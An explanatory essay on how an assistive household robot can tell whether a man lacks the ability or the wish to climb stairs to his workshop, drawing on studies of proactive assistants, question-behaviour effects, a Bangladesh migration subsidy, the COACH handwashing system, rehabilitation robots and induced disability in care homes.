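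People sometimes refuse an offer without taking it in. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), a paper on when a programming assistant should show its suggestions, cites an earlier finding that developers often dismiss badly timed suggestions without reading them. A refusal of that kind isn't evidence about what the person can do or wants to do, so a robot should check that the person took in the offer before it draws conclusions from the answer.

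### Three questions

The robot can also ask him directly. To learn his believed ability, p̂, it can ask "Can you climb the stairs?" The question "Would you like to go up to the workshop?" is meant to be about value, but he may answer it by weighing the whole outing, including the climb. "Would you go if I carried you?" is about the assisted trip, so his answer depends mainly on v.

Suppose the robot asks the man whether he would like to go up to the workshop, and he says "Not really." Any of the four men in the earlier table could say that. The robot asks if he would go if it carried him, and he says he would. If he means it, he wants to go. The robot then asks if he could manage the stairs himself, and he says "Not since the fall." He now looks like a man who wants to go and cannot, but he would have given the same three answers if he could climb the stairs but believed he couldn't.

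| | "Can you climb the stairs?" | "Would you like to go up?" | "Would you go if I carried you?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can and wants | Yes, if he knows it | Yes, unless the climb puts him off | Yes |
| Can and does not want | Yes, if he knows it | No | No |
| Cannot and wants | No, if he knows it | Yes, unless the climb puts him off | Yes |
| Cannot and does not want | No, if he knows it | No | No |

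A fourth wording, "Will you go up this week?", best predicts whether the man will go up but reveals the least about why. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, note that people base predictions on both how feasible and how desirable an action is, while their stated intentions depend more on its desirability. Predictions also correlate more strongly than intentions do with what people later do. A prediction comes close to reporting whether p̂v > c, which the robot could already tell from the man staying downstairs.

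Suppose that 80% of men who want the workshop say they would go if carried, and that 20% of men who do not want it say the same. The 20% is twice the rate assumed for the real trip, because agreeing to an imaginary trip commits a man to nothing. Suppose also that 60% of men who can climb the stairs say they can, as do 20% of men who cannot. With the earlier payoffs, asking "Would you go if I carried you?" is then worth 1.04 to the robot's decision, and asking "Can you climb the stairs?" is worth only 0.40. Asking the first question, and then the second if he says yes, is worth 1.49.

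The robot can also ask the question about being carried instead of making the assisted trip, and run the skill test only after a yes. This sequence is worth 2.41 before deductions. Subtracting 0.1 for the question and 1 for the test when it happens leaves 1.87, slightly more than the 1.77 for the assisted trip followed by the test. But this assumes candid answers. If 30% of uninterested men said yes, the 1.87 would drop to 1.57, and the robot would do better to start with the assisted trip.

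### Whether he is right about what he can do

With the reliabilities assumed above, a "yes, I can" raises the probability that he can climb from 0.50 to 0.75, and a "no" lowers it to 0.33. The skill test moved it to 0.95 or 0.10. His answer is weaker evidence because he can only report his belief about whether he can climb, and he may not report it accurately.

His belief about what he can do may be out of date, and he may now be more or less able than he thinks. He may also say he can manage because needing help embarrasses him, or understate what he can do because he expects the robot to withdraw help he relies on. Answers can also change with the setting. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025), a review of what happens when patients fill in questionnaires, includes a randomised British study in which the context of the questionnaire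 changed how much impact people said their illness had. The study doesn't show which answers were more accurate.

The robot can reduce some of these errors by asking about a past event. If it asks "When did you last climb the stairs, and how did it go?", he has to remember what happened rather than judge his own ability, and the date shows how old his belief is. If he answers "the second week, and I fell", the robot should give his "I can't" less weight than if he had tried yesterday. It can also compare his reports with tasks it has watched him do, such as carrying a full kettle. If he regularly says he cannot do things it has seen him do, it has a reason to discount his answer about the stairs too, although people can judge their ability accurately for one task and not for another.

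### Ask, offer or act

A robot that asks about everything is a chore to use, so researchers have tried to work out when it should act without asking. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) sort robots into three levels by what information they are given in advance. At the lowest level, the robot is given both the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. At the middle level, it is given only the goal. At the highest, it is given neither and has to decide what needs doing.

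Patel and Chernova judge a robot by comparing a person's life with and without it. They take the change in the value of the goals achieved and subtract the change in the person's effort, which includes answering the robot's questions, teaching it, and supervising it while they don't yet trust it. A robot can do well by saving a man work he would have done anyway, or by achieving something that otherwise wouldn't have happened, such as getting him back to his workshop.

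Their experiment tests almost only whether the robot saves work. In three simulated households, residents follow routines over several weeks while the robot moves objects to where it predicts they will be needed. The resident may leave an object there, put it back or take it somewhere else. The residents' goals stay the same throughout, so the robot can add almost nothing to the value achieved. A robot trained on the routines of the man downstairs would never suggest the workshop, because his ninety-day log contains no trip to it.

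The results are more useful for showing what happens when a robot acts without asking. Two earlier methods scored above 0.6 out of 1 on fixed recordings of residents' actions, but 0.216 and 0.002 with a simulated resident, played by a language model, who reacted. A robot that asked a language model to guess the resident's next moves caused so much undoing that it added a net amount of work equal to 174.5% of the resident's normal number of actions. Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, saved a net 17.7% with the same kind of resident and 30.8% with one who followed a fixed script.

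GAP tracks how often the resident builds on each kind of help instead of undoing it, and briefly stops repeating help that the resident has just rejected. Patel and Chernova also tried leaving rejected actions out of the training data for one of the earlier methods, to stop it from compounding its own errors, but this reduced the work saved for the scripted resident by 14.3 percentage points. A refusal is useful evidence about which offers to stop making, even though it is weak evidence about whether a man can climb. All the residents were simulated, and the researchers say that user studies should check how well they represent real people.

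In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional programmers working with an assistant that offered suggestions for improving their code without being asked. It made 229 suggestions over five days. It could offer one when a request was unclear, when a programmer had just declined one of its edits, or when a programmer had committed a change (saved finished work to the project's history). The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions after a commit and dismissed 62% of those after a declined edit. They interpreted well-timed suggestions faster than ones they had asked for (45.4 seconds against 101.4).

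The offers made at those moments differed in content as well as timing, since one was a review of finished work and the other was a second try at a rejected edit. The team also included staff of JetBrains, which owns the programming tool. Still, the pattern suggests that whether people refuse an offer depends partly on when it is made. A household robot would do better to mention the workshop when the man has finished his lunch than when he is struggling with a button, and it should not answer a refusal with another version of the same offer.

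*ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that uses sensors to decide when to help. In a study with 20 users, participants found messages asking whether they needed help less useful than messages that gave them something to act on. By that standard, "I can take you up at three and fetch you at four" is a better offer than "Do you need help with the stairs?" It also lets the person accept without agreeing that he needs help.

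The evidence on whether a robot should help without being asked is mixed. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Baraglia and colleagues in which people worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could, although most wanted to control when it stepped in. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people solved an escape room with a humanoid robot. Pairs whose robot spoke only when addressed had the higher success rate (92.86%), but the researchers report this only as a descriptive difference. Responses also varied with personality and earlier experience of robots and language models, which is a reason for a robot to ask each person early on how proactive it should be.

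### How many options, and how often to confirm

Heitzig and Potham derive some of this restraint from their human power measure, which rises with the number of goals a person can attain. Offering the man more things can raise that number, but their agent limits what it offers because it models him as someone who makes mistakes, and a longer menu gives him more ways to pick something he did not mean.

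In their example, the robot chooses how many options, k, to put in front of a person, and each option leads to a different outcome. The person picks the one they want with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β again measures how reliably they choose. With the exponent of 2 used earlier, the person's power is log₂(kC²), which is highest when k is about e^β − 1. For β = 2, that is six options and 1.09 bits. A menu of 20 would give him only 0.65 bits, because he would pick what he wanted just 28% of the time.

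The best menu by this measure is still long. It has six options, and the man picks the wrong one 40% of the time. If he were more reliable, with β = 3, the robot would offer him 19 options and he would be wrong 47% of the time. Errors this frequent would be irritating in a kitchen, and they would make the menu a poor test, because the robot could hardly tell whether he chose an option by preference or by mistake. To learn from his choice, the robot should offer fewer options than are best by this measure, perhaps the workshop, the garden and staying where he is.

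The agent also asks for confirmation. Suppose the man gives the wrong command 10% of the time and makes mistakes at the same rate when asked to confirm. If he fails to confirm, he starts again. With each step of delay discounted by 1%, his chance of getting what he meant is 0.89 if the agent obeys at once. It rises to 0.964 if the agent asks for one confirmation, but falls to 0.958 if it asks for two, because he more often fails to confirm a correct command. If he made mistakes only 1% of the time, obeying at once would be slightly better than asking. Heitzig and Potham add that confirmation before an irreversible action has the further benefit of leaving the decision with him for longer.

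These results are theoretical and assume that mistakes are random. A man who agreed to a stair lift to avoid seeming ungrateful would probably agree again for the same reason. Repeating the question would not reveal his mistake, but asking him on another day what he would use the lift for might reveal it.

### Help he did not ask for

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether people resent help they have not requested. They asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. In the scenario, the workers either asked for help or received an unprompted offer, from a colleague or from ChatGPT. They then rated how much the helper threatened their sense of competence. For a colleague, the average rating was 1.83 when the workers asked for help and 2.83 when the offer was unprompted. For ChatGPT, the ratings were 2.37 and 2.70. Help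 from ChatGPT was thus somewhat threatening even when requested, and slightly more so when unprompted.

A preregistered follow-up with 571 workers compared an assistant that offered help and waited for an answer with one that produced a draft without asking. The threat ratings were 2.93 for the offer, 2.84 for the draft and 2.47 for help on request. The difference between the offer and the draft was not statistically significant, so asking "Would you like me to proceed?" did not measurably make the help less threatening. People were also less willing to accept unrequested help, and the threat ratings statistically accounted for part of that reluctance.

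The workers were reacting to imagined scenes, and nobody observed whether they would refuse help in practice. Both kinds of unrequested help also involved the assistant taking on part of their work. Telling the man that the workshop is warm doesn't suggest taking over his work, and neither experiment tested an offer of that kind. The finding mainly makes it harder for the robot to interpret a refusal when it has offered to do the job. A man who cannot climb but badly wants to may be the most sensitive to such an offer, and if he refuses out of pride, the robot will wrongly infer that he has lost interest.

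People who work alongside real robots may feel differently. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 14 of 20 participants preferred asking a human for help to receiving it unasked, but they showed strong interest in robots that would step in by themselves. Nine worried about robots responding too promptly, and some suggested a short conversation first about what the worker needed that day. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 13 of 16 users rated the timing of the assistant's interventions positively overall, but one described feeling "pressure" when it replied while they were still forming a thought.

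Harari and Amir suggest letting people set how much initiative an assistant may take, making its offers easy to postpone, and acknowledging a person's competence before helping. They have not tested these suggestions. The robot could apply them by agreeing with the man once, on a good day, which things it may bring up and when. Later offers would then be partly his idea. It could also defer to his skill, for instance by saying "You know that bench better than I do. Is there anything you want from it?" After speaking, it should give him time to answer.

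Politeness causes the opposite error. He may agree to an outing he doesn't want because he likes the robot or thinks it has gone to some trouble. Harari and Amir found that people were less willing to accept unrequested help from ChatGPT than from a colleague (4.91 against 5.46). They may feel less obliged to a machine, but dislike of the technology would produce the same gap. The robot should avoid announcing that it has already heated the room for him. It can also ask a question he can't answer with a polite "yes", such as whether he would rather spend the afternoon in the workshop or the garden. If he later asks for another trip, that is the best evidence that he wants to go, because politeness doesn't explain the request.

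### When asking changes what he does

Asking people about an action can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In one study that Wood and colleagues describe, asking students if they intended to exercise raised the share who later reported exercising from 14% to 26%. If the robot's question had this effect, it would steer the person and weaken the robot's evidence, because a climb the day after a question is not fully unprompted.

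Most effects are much smaller. Across 116 tests with almost 55,000 people, Wood and colleagues found an average difference of 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30). If 10% of people would take an action unasked, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 15%. They also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Small studies reported suspiciously large effects, and when the researchers used a standard correction to fill in 18 presumed missing studies, the average fell to 0.15, which would raise the share from 10% to only about 13%.

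Later evidence is less favourable still. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an average effect of 0.06. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting harder, the average effect was −0.02, not statistically different from zero. In the other 37, it was 0.09. Long and colleagues found a larger effect in patients, who were 17% more likely to show the outcome after answering questions, but this estimate comes from 13 comparisons in seven articles, and the results varied widely. The preregistered trials are the best guide, and they suggest that a single question about the workshop would hardly change how often the man goes there.

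Wood and colleagues' comparisons support the same conclusion about the stairs. The effect was weaker for difficult actions, outside the laboratory, among people who were not students, and as more time passed after the question. It was 0.29 when researchers asked people to predict their behaviour and 0.12 when they asked about intentions, although the difference was not significant. This is a modest reason to ask the man what he would like rather than whether he will go up this week. The robot could also wait a few days after asking before treating his behaviour as unprompted again.

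Questions can affect feelings too. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a set of expert recommendations, cites randomised studies in which people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who had not. So the robot should ask what he would enjoy upstairs, not whether he is afraid of never getting there again.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers who questioned people once. In Long and colleagues' review, 87% of the studies involved a single exposure, so there was too little variation to test the effect of repetition. A household robot could ask someone about the same activity every morning for three months, and these trials provide little evidence of how that would affect the person.

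## Making the option easier

The robot can make the climb easier and see what the man does, without having to ask whether he would go up if it were easier. It lowers c, the effort an attempt takes, in stages and notes when he starts to try. Since he tries when p̂v > c, his response at each stage shows whether p̂v exceeds a known level of c.

Suppose the stairs are dark and cluttered, so an attempt takes him 6 units of effort. The robot clears the boxes and fits a brighter bulb, which reduces the effort to 3. Then it puts a chair on the half-landing where he can rest, which reduces the effort to 1.

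| | c = 6 | c = 3 | c = 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p̂v = 3.6 | Stays down | Goes up | Goes up | p̂v is between 3 and 6 |
| p̂v = 2 | Stays down | Stays down | Goes up | p̂v is between 1 and 3 |
| p̂v = 0.45 | Stays down | Stays down | Stays down | p̂v is 1 or less |

Smaller steps would narrow the range of p̂v, but they still could not separate belief from value or reveal p. Even the man in the bottom row, who never goes up, may care a good deal about the workshop but be almost sure he would fail (p̂ = 0.03, v = 15).

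To tell a man who wants to climb but doubts he can from a confident man with little interest, the robot has to change p̂ as well. If it supports both men in a harness they trust, p̂ might rise to 0.95 for each. With a cost of 3, a man with v = 20 goes up because his p̂v is 19, while a man with v = 2 stays where he is because his p̂v is only 1.9. The assisted trip worked in the same way. But if the harness makes success nearly certain, the robot can't learn from the climb whether the man could have done it without the harness.

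### A bus fare in Bangladesh

A subsidy can lower the cost of an attempt without doing any of the work, so it changes almost only c. *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology* (Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak, 2014) used a subsidy to study families in the Rangpur region of Bangladesh, who go short of food every year before the main rice harvest. Nearby towns had paid work during those months, but most households sent nobody to do it. An observer could have concluded either that they did not want to go or that they could not.

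In 2008, the researchers randomly divided 100 villages into four groups. In one group, they offered poor households 600 taka (about $8.50), slightly more than the return fare, if a member went away to work. In another, they offered the same sum as an interest-free loan. A third group received only information about jobs and wages, and a control group received nothing. Migrants with the cash or the loan could collect a further 200 taka by reporting in at their destination.

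In the control group, 36.0% of households sent someone, and information made no difference (35.9%). The cash raised the figure to 59.0% and the loan to 56.8%. So about 36% of households would have sent someone anyway, and about 22% did so only because of the offer. The other 42% sent no one even with the fare paid. Some of them may have had no interest in going, but others may have been held back by something other than the fare, such as fear of leaving a sick parent.

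The subsidy then ended, so later migration could show whether people had gone only for the money. A year later, 46.7% of households in the cash and loan villages sent a migrant, compared with 37.5% elsewhere. In a lesser hungry season in 2011, the figures were 39% and 32%. Between 40% and 50% of the households that had migrated because of the offer therefore did so again without it. Bryan and colleagues estimate that the first trip raised these families' consumption by 30 to 35%, which gave them good reason to go again.

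The first trip may also have made later trips more likely to succeed. Of the people who migrated in 2011 after receiving the offer in 2008, 60% went back to the same employer. A rickshaw owner, for example, has to trust a stranger with his vehicle, and a migrant who has earned that trust has a better chance of finding work the following year. The probe probably raised p, so repeat trips are evidence of what these households could do after the experiment, not before it.

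Bryan and colleagues suggest that the families had stayed home because they were close to starvation and could not risk paying for a trip that might not lead to work. In 2011 they tested this with new offers. A loan that required migration raised the migration rate by 15.6 percentage points, and an insurance contract that paid out according to rainfall raised it by 13.9 points. A loan with no conditions raised it by 9.9 points, which was not statistically different from zero. These results fit fear of failure better than a simple shortage of cash, though the differences between the offers are small compared with their margins of error. The researchers' model could reproduce the results only if households were implausibly afraid of risk. The experiment showed that something other than lack of interest had kept many families at home, but it did not fully explain what.

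Later trials were disappointing. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary working paper, reports that loans raised migration by 25 to 40 percentage points in the pilots of 2008 and 2014. When the programme grew to more than 150,000 households a year, the effect was at most 12 points in 2018, and smaller in 2017. It was zero in districts that had not been part of the pilots. Evidence Action, the charity behind the programme, also says that the 2017 trial found no rise in income or consumption. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, counts two trials with strong positive results and two in which migration did not rise significantly.

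Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the decline to how loan officers chose whom to approach. The lender judged officers by the number of loans they made, and the easiest people to lend to were those already planning to travel. In 2018, just over half of the households due to receive an offer remembered one. The researchers estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching people who would have gone anyway as those who needed the loan. An assistive robot that counts accepted offers as successes could make the same mistake by helping the man most with things he was about to do anyway.

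We also can't tell whether a single household that took the loan and travelled would have gone without the loan. Economists can detect the 22% only by comparing large groups. The robot has one man to observe, but it can remove the help, restore it, and compare his behaviour across weeks. Economists can hardly do this with a household, because migration happens once or twice a year and changes people's prospects.

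### When help does part of the work

Paying a rickshaw puller's bus fare doesn't help him pull the rickshaw. Most help in a home, however, makes a task less daunting and also raises the person's chance of success. A robot that steadies a man on the stairs reduces his fear, but also does some of the balancing for him. If he reaches the top, this shows that he can climb the stairs with the robot's help, but not whether he can climb them alone.

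Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to his being able to climb unaided. With a harness taking much of their weight, men who can climb unaided reach the top 98% of the time, and men who can't still reach it 85% of the time. His success would therefore raise the probability only to 54%. A failure would lower it to 12%, but failures happen in fewer than one trial in ten. Reducing the support makes success more informative.

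| Support | Success if he can climb | Success if he cannot | Chance he can climb, after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Light harness | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The robot should therefore withdraw its help in stages. It starts with enough support to keep him safe and reduces it after each success, until he either needs it back or reaches the bottom row, which is the unaided skill test. It should remove only one kind of support at a time, because if it stops steadying him and stops telling him where to put his feet on the same day, either change could cause a stumble. It can leave the brighter bulb in place, because he will have that light whenever he climbs.

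If he succeeds alone after three weeks of this, he can climb now. He may have been able to all along, or the practice may have strengthened his legs. The difference hardly matters for most decisions, since he does not need a lift either way. It does matter if the robot is checking whether its earlier estimate was right, or predicting whether he will need practice with the next task too.

Special education teachers have used graded prompting for decades, and it provides a ready-made procedure. A teacher who wants a pupil to put on a coat might go from least to most help:

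1. Hand over the coat and wait a few seconds.
2. Say "Put your coat on."
3. Point to the sleeve, or show how to do it.
4. Guide the pupil's arm part of the way.
5. Guide the whole movement.

The teacher goes to the next step only if the pupil does not respond, and records the step at which the pupil succeeds. Over several weeks, that record shows whether the pupil needs less help. A pupil who starts after step 2 can make the movements but needed a cue or a reason to begin. A pupil who succeeds only at step 5 may lack the skill, or may be letting the teacher do it because they do not want to put on the coat. The ladder is therefore better for finding which help works than for finding why the pupil needs it.

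The teacher can also go from most to least help, beginning with full guidance and reducing it as the pupil improves. This prevents many errors, which is useful when a mistake is dangerous or discouraging, but it gives help before anyone knows whether the pupil needs it. Going from least to most help avoids that problem but leads to more failed attempts. It can also teach pupils to wait for help, which teachers call prompt dependence and which looks like inability in the records. On the stairs, where a failed attempt could cause a fall, the robot should begin with more support than it expects him to need. For safe tasks such as making tea, it can go from least to most help.

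### COACH

COACH is a machine that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. It monitors the sink through a ceiling camera and gives graded prompts automatically. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes how it chooses at each point whether to wait, play a short spoken instruction, play a more detailed one that uses the person's name, add a video demonstration, or call a caregiver.

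The program cannot observe the person's mind, so it estimates the probabilities of three hidden traits and updates them from the position of the hands and towel.

| Hidden trait | Possible values | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the task | Never, no, yes | During a wash |
| Responsiveness | None, or the level of prompt that works | From one wash to the next |
| Level of dementia | Three levels | Not during the trial |

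A long pause, for example, lowers the estimate of awareness. The program combines these traits with the state of the task, such as whether the hands are soapy and the water is running, in a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard method for planning when some relevant facts are hidden. The model has 207,360 possible states, and the program looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over time.

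Finishing the wash earns a large reward. Every prompt carries a penalty, which is larger for more specific prompts because they make people feel less independent, and larger still if the person is already aware of what to do. Giving two prompts in a row adds a further penalty, and calling the caregiver carries a large one if the person is aware or responsive. Hoey and colleagues set all these values by hand and say that future versions should draw them from caregivers and users.

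COACH also discounts some of what it observes after giving help. If someone's hands leave the taps unprompted, the program infers that the water may now be running. If they leave just after a prompt to use the soap, it does not infer this, because the person may have left the taps to follow the prompt. A household robot interpreting someone's behaviour should likewise take into account what its own help would have led them to do.

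In simulations, COACH's policy had an average reward of 4.9 across all types of user. A simple set of hand-written rules averaged 3.8, which was not significantly worse, and always calling the caregiver averaged −97. With the most capable simulated users, doing nothing scored higher than COACH (9.7 against 8.3). A system that is prepared to help is therefore somewhat worse than no system for people who do not need it, even when it is designed to hold back.

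*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of COACH with six residents of a care home in Toronto, five with moderate dementia and one with severe dementia. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. For the first two weeks, a caregiver helped as usual. For the next two, COACH gave the prompts while the caregiver watched from the hallway, ready to step in if COACH called her or someone was at risk. The researchers then repeated both phases.

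The residents with moderate dementia averaged 4.4 of the five steps without human help in the caregiver phases and 4.9 with COACH. The caregiver's interventions fell from 1.7 per wash to 0.6. One woman went from 3.6 steps to 5.0 when the researchers introduced COACH, dropped to 4.5 when they took it away, and returned to 5.0 when they brought it back. Because the gains shrank without COACH, Mihailidis and colleagues attribute them to COACH and not to learning.

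The researchers counted a step as independent if no human helped, even if COACH had prompted it. The results therefore show that a machine can replace some of a caregiver's reminders, but not how well the residents could have managed without reminders. The caregiver phases don't show this either, because she helped whenever she thought it necessary and may have stepped in too soon.

Some evidence suggests that she did. Only 30 of COACH's 147 correct prompts led the person to complete the step, and five of those 30 involved the woman with severe dementia. The other five residents completed 25 prompted steps in roughly 100 washes, or about 0.25 per wash, while the total gain was nearly 0.5 steps per wash. So prompts that people followed can explain at most about half of the improvement. Mihailidis and colleagues noticed that residents sometimes resumed by themselves after a pause longer than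 most caregivers would tolerate, so extra time may have been what helped them.

Mistaken prompts could make people seem less able than they were. COACH gave 152 mistaken prompts, and 107 of these were to use the soap, often when the person had already finished and was drying their hands. One resident told the machine to "Shut up." People who became confused or irritated were less likely to finish the task.

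Another woman could do every step but consistently left out the soap. When COACH prompted her, she would often reply "No thank you, I don't want to." COACH had no microphone, and its model did not allow for a person who understood a prompt and declined it. In one wash that Hoey and colleagues describe in detail, it classified her as unaware of the task and unresponsive to prompts, and called for help. The caregiver pointed to the soap and the woman used it. Perhaps she disliked being prompted by a screen, or perhaps she went along with the caregiver to be polite. COACH may have mistaken unwillingness for a symptom of dementia.

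Its long-term estimate of dementia also poorly predicted who could wash their hands. It placed five of the six residents at the most impaired level, including two who completed almost every step without help from anyone. It gave a better rating to the sixth, who had the highest score on a standard memory and reasoning test but needed more help at the sink than the others with moderate dementia. A capability model in a home could make a similar error if it applied one general estimate of disability to every task.

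The trial had only six participants, so it demonstrates the effect more than it measures it, and there are few similar studies to compare it with. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a systematic review of aids for people with dementia, found only three articles on handwashing. It also describes a study of five people whose carers used pictures, coloured cups and magnifying mirrors to make cleaning their teeth easier. Four of the five became more independent. A coloured cup, unlike a prompt, can stay by the basin permanently, so there is less need to find out how the person would manage without it.

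### Robots that reduce their own assistance

Rehabilitation robots support a patient's arm or leg during exercises, and the amount of support has to change as the patient recovers. A controller that assists as needed adjusts it after each repetition. In a simple version,

next assistance = f × current assistance + g × error

where the error is how far the movement fell short. The second term adds help after a poor repetition. The first removes it, because f is slightly below 1, so the robot gives a little less each time unless the patient's errors show that the help is needed.

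Without that steady reduction, the robot can end up doing everything. Suppose a movement takes 10 units of force and a patient starts by supplying all of it. After each repetition he reduces his force by 5%, and he and the robot each add force equal to 40% of any shortfall. If the robot never reduces its own force (f = 1), he supplies only 2.8 units after 50 repetitions, and his force keeps falling toward zero. The movement still looks almost perfect because the robot makes up the difference. If the robot reduces its force by 20% each time (f = 0.8), he settles at 7.3 units and the robot at 1.8, leaving a small shortfall of 0.9 that keeps him working.

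This easing off, called slackening, happens with real patients. *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht et al., 2008) describes an arm robot for people who had had strokes. A term in its controller steadily reduced the robot's force, and when the researchers removed that term, the robot took over more of the lifting. Israel and colleagues (2006) compared robotic and human help for people with spinal cord injuries as they practised walking on a treadmill. The patients used less energy with the robot than with human help when they just followed its movements, but much of the difference disappeared when they tried as hard as they could.

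Because of slackening, the amount of help a person receives is a poor measure of how much they need. In the example, the robot was supplying more than 7 of the 10 units to a man who could supply all 10 himself. He may not have been lazy or even aware of it, since people tend to put in less effort when a movement goes well. If the household robot holds the man on the stairs, it should measure how much of his weight he carries and reduce its support a little on each trip.

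More recent assistants limit their help in other ways. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant (2025) stops when the programmer has a real decision to make, and Patel and Chernova's household robot (2026) cuts back on help that residents undo. Neither signal would reveal that a person has started doing less for himself. A resident who has gradually stopped fetching his own cup has no reason to put back the one the robot brings him.

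### When help reduces ability

A person may slacken only while being helped, but help may also leave them less able afterwards. Avorn and Langer (1982), in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, suspected that some of the decline in care homes came from how staff treated residents rather than from disease or age. They randomly assigned 72 residents, average age 78, to three groups and tested them all on a simple jigsaw puzzle. Over four sessions, one group received extensive help with the puzzle, and another received encouragement and as little help as possible. The third group had no sessions. All three groups then took the test again.

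The residents who were encouraged improved, and those who were helped got worse. Both groups spent four sessions with the puzzle and with someone who paid attention to them, so neither company nor familiarity with the pieces explains the difference. But one group had both more encouragement and less help, so we also need the comparison with residents who had no sessions to tell whether help did harm or merely failed to do good. The helped group's decline suggests harm.

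The trial was small, with about 24 people in each group if they were evenly divided, and it covered one unimportant task over a short period, so it cannot show what months of help with dressing would do. A lower score could also have several causes, with different remedies. The helped residents may have lost practice (a fall in p), decided that they were no good at puzzles (a fall in p̂), or learned to wait for someone to step in (a fall in effort).

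A fall in p̂ alone would be enough to mislead the household robot. Suppose the man can climb the stairs (p = 0.8), is fairly sure of it (p̂ = 0.7) and values an afternoon in the workshop at 5. His p̂v is 3.5, which is more than the effort of the climb (3), so he would go up by himself. The robot does not know this and carries him up every day for two weeks to see whether he enjoys the workshop. He comes to think he must need carrying, and p̂ drops to 0.5. His p̂v is now 2.5, so when the robot stops carrying him, he stays downstairs. The robot concludes that he could never manage alone, although its probe stopped him from trying. If he then goes months without climbing, p may fall too.

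COACH did no visible harm of this kind. The two residents who could already wash their hands did as well with COACH as without it, and Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that people could start using it early in dementia. However, those two were at or near the maximum score throughout and had only four weeks of prompts. COACH also gave instructions and left people to carry them out, which is closer to the encouragement in the nursing home than to the help given there.

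The robot can reduce the risk by first trying help that leaves the climbing to him. It can wait longer, clear the stairs, and encourage him, and only then offer an arm or a harness. One assisted trip to find out whether he wants to go is unlikely to do much harm. If he enjoys it and asks to go again, the robot should carry a little less of his weight the next time and tell him how much of the climb he did himself.

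## Rewarding an attempt

Making the climb easier lowers c. The robot could instead leave the stairs as they are and promise the man a reward for climbing them, such as money, a favourite supper or an evening at his brother's house. If he then goes up, the robot learns something about his legs that it could not learn from three months of watching. How much it learns depends on whether the reward is for reaching the workshop or just for trying.

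### How large the reward has to be

Suppose the reward is worth r to him. If the robot pays only when he reaches the top, success is worth v + r, and he tries when p̂(v + r) > c. This rearranges to

r > c/p̂ − v

If the robot pays him for trying, he gets r whether or not he reaches the workshop. He then tries when p̂v + r > c, or

r > c − p̂v

Take a cold week when an attempt costs him 4 and an afternoon in the workshop is worth 2.

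| His belief | Reward needed if the robot pays for success | Reward needed if the robot pays for trying |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (p̂ = 0.8) | 3 | 2.4 |
| Doubtful (p̂ = 0.1) | 38 | 3.8 |

When the robot pays for trying, the doubtful man needs somewhat more than the confident man to set off. He needs nearly 13 times as much as the confident man when it pays only for success, because he thinks he has only a one in ten chance of being paid. If the robot offers 10 for reaching the workshop, the confident man sets off and the doubtful man stays where he is. The robot might then mistake his self-doubt for weak legs, since even a generous offer did not move him.

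The size of this error depends on how common self-doubt is. Suppose there are 100 men with v = 2 and c = 4. Fifty can climb the stairs (p = 0.8), but half of those doubt it (p̂ = 0.1). The other fifty cannot (p = 0.1) and know it. If the robot offers 10 for success, only the 25 confident men try, and 20 of them reach the top. Of the 80 men who don't reach the top, 30 can climb. If the robot instead pays slightly more than 3.8 for trying, all 100 try and 55 fail, of whom only 10 can climb. However, this offer also leads the fifty men who cannot climb to attempt the stairs.

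Paying for success can also be expensive. If the doubtful man actually has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, a reward of 38 for success would cost the robot 30.4 on average, compared with 3.8 for rewarding an attempt.

In principle, the robot can work out his belief p̂ by finding the smallest reward that works under each scheme and dividing the reward for trying by the reward for success (3.8/38 = 0.1, and 2.4/3 = 0.8). If it also knows c, it can work out v. In practice, he would soon notice that refusing leads to a better offer. And if he accepts one offer and reaches the top, p̂ rises, so the second measurement no longer describes his original belief.

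### Success, failure and no attempt

| What he does | What it suggests about his ability | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the top | He can climb | Whether doubt or lack of interest had kept him downstairs |
| Makes a real attempt and fails | He probably cannot climb at present | Whether he wants the workshop, and whether practice or a better technique would get him there |
| Does not try | Very little | Whether he doubts himself, finds the climb more painful than the robot assumed, distrusts the offer or dislikes being paid |

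A failure is informative only if the man really tried. If the robot rewards him for trying, he can put one foot on the bottom step, give up and still get the reward. The robot should therefore agree with him beforehand on what counts as an attempt, using something it can measure, such as how much weight he puts on his leading leg. It should also allow for bad luck. A man with p = 0.8 fails one climb in five, but if the climbs are independent, he fails two in a row only 4% of the time.

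Even a man who has no use for the workshop (v = 0) will set off if the reward for trying is above 4. So rewarding an attempt, unlike offering the assisted trip, reveals almost nothing about whether he wants to go. A rewarded attempt is best treated as a test of skill, and on the earlier figures the robot should not run one after he has refused the assisted trip.

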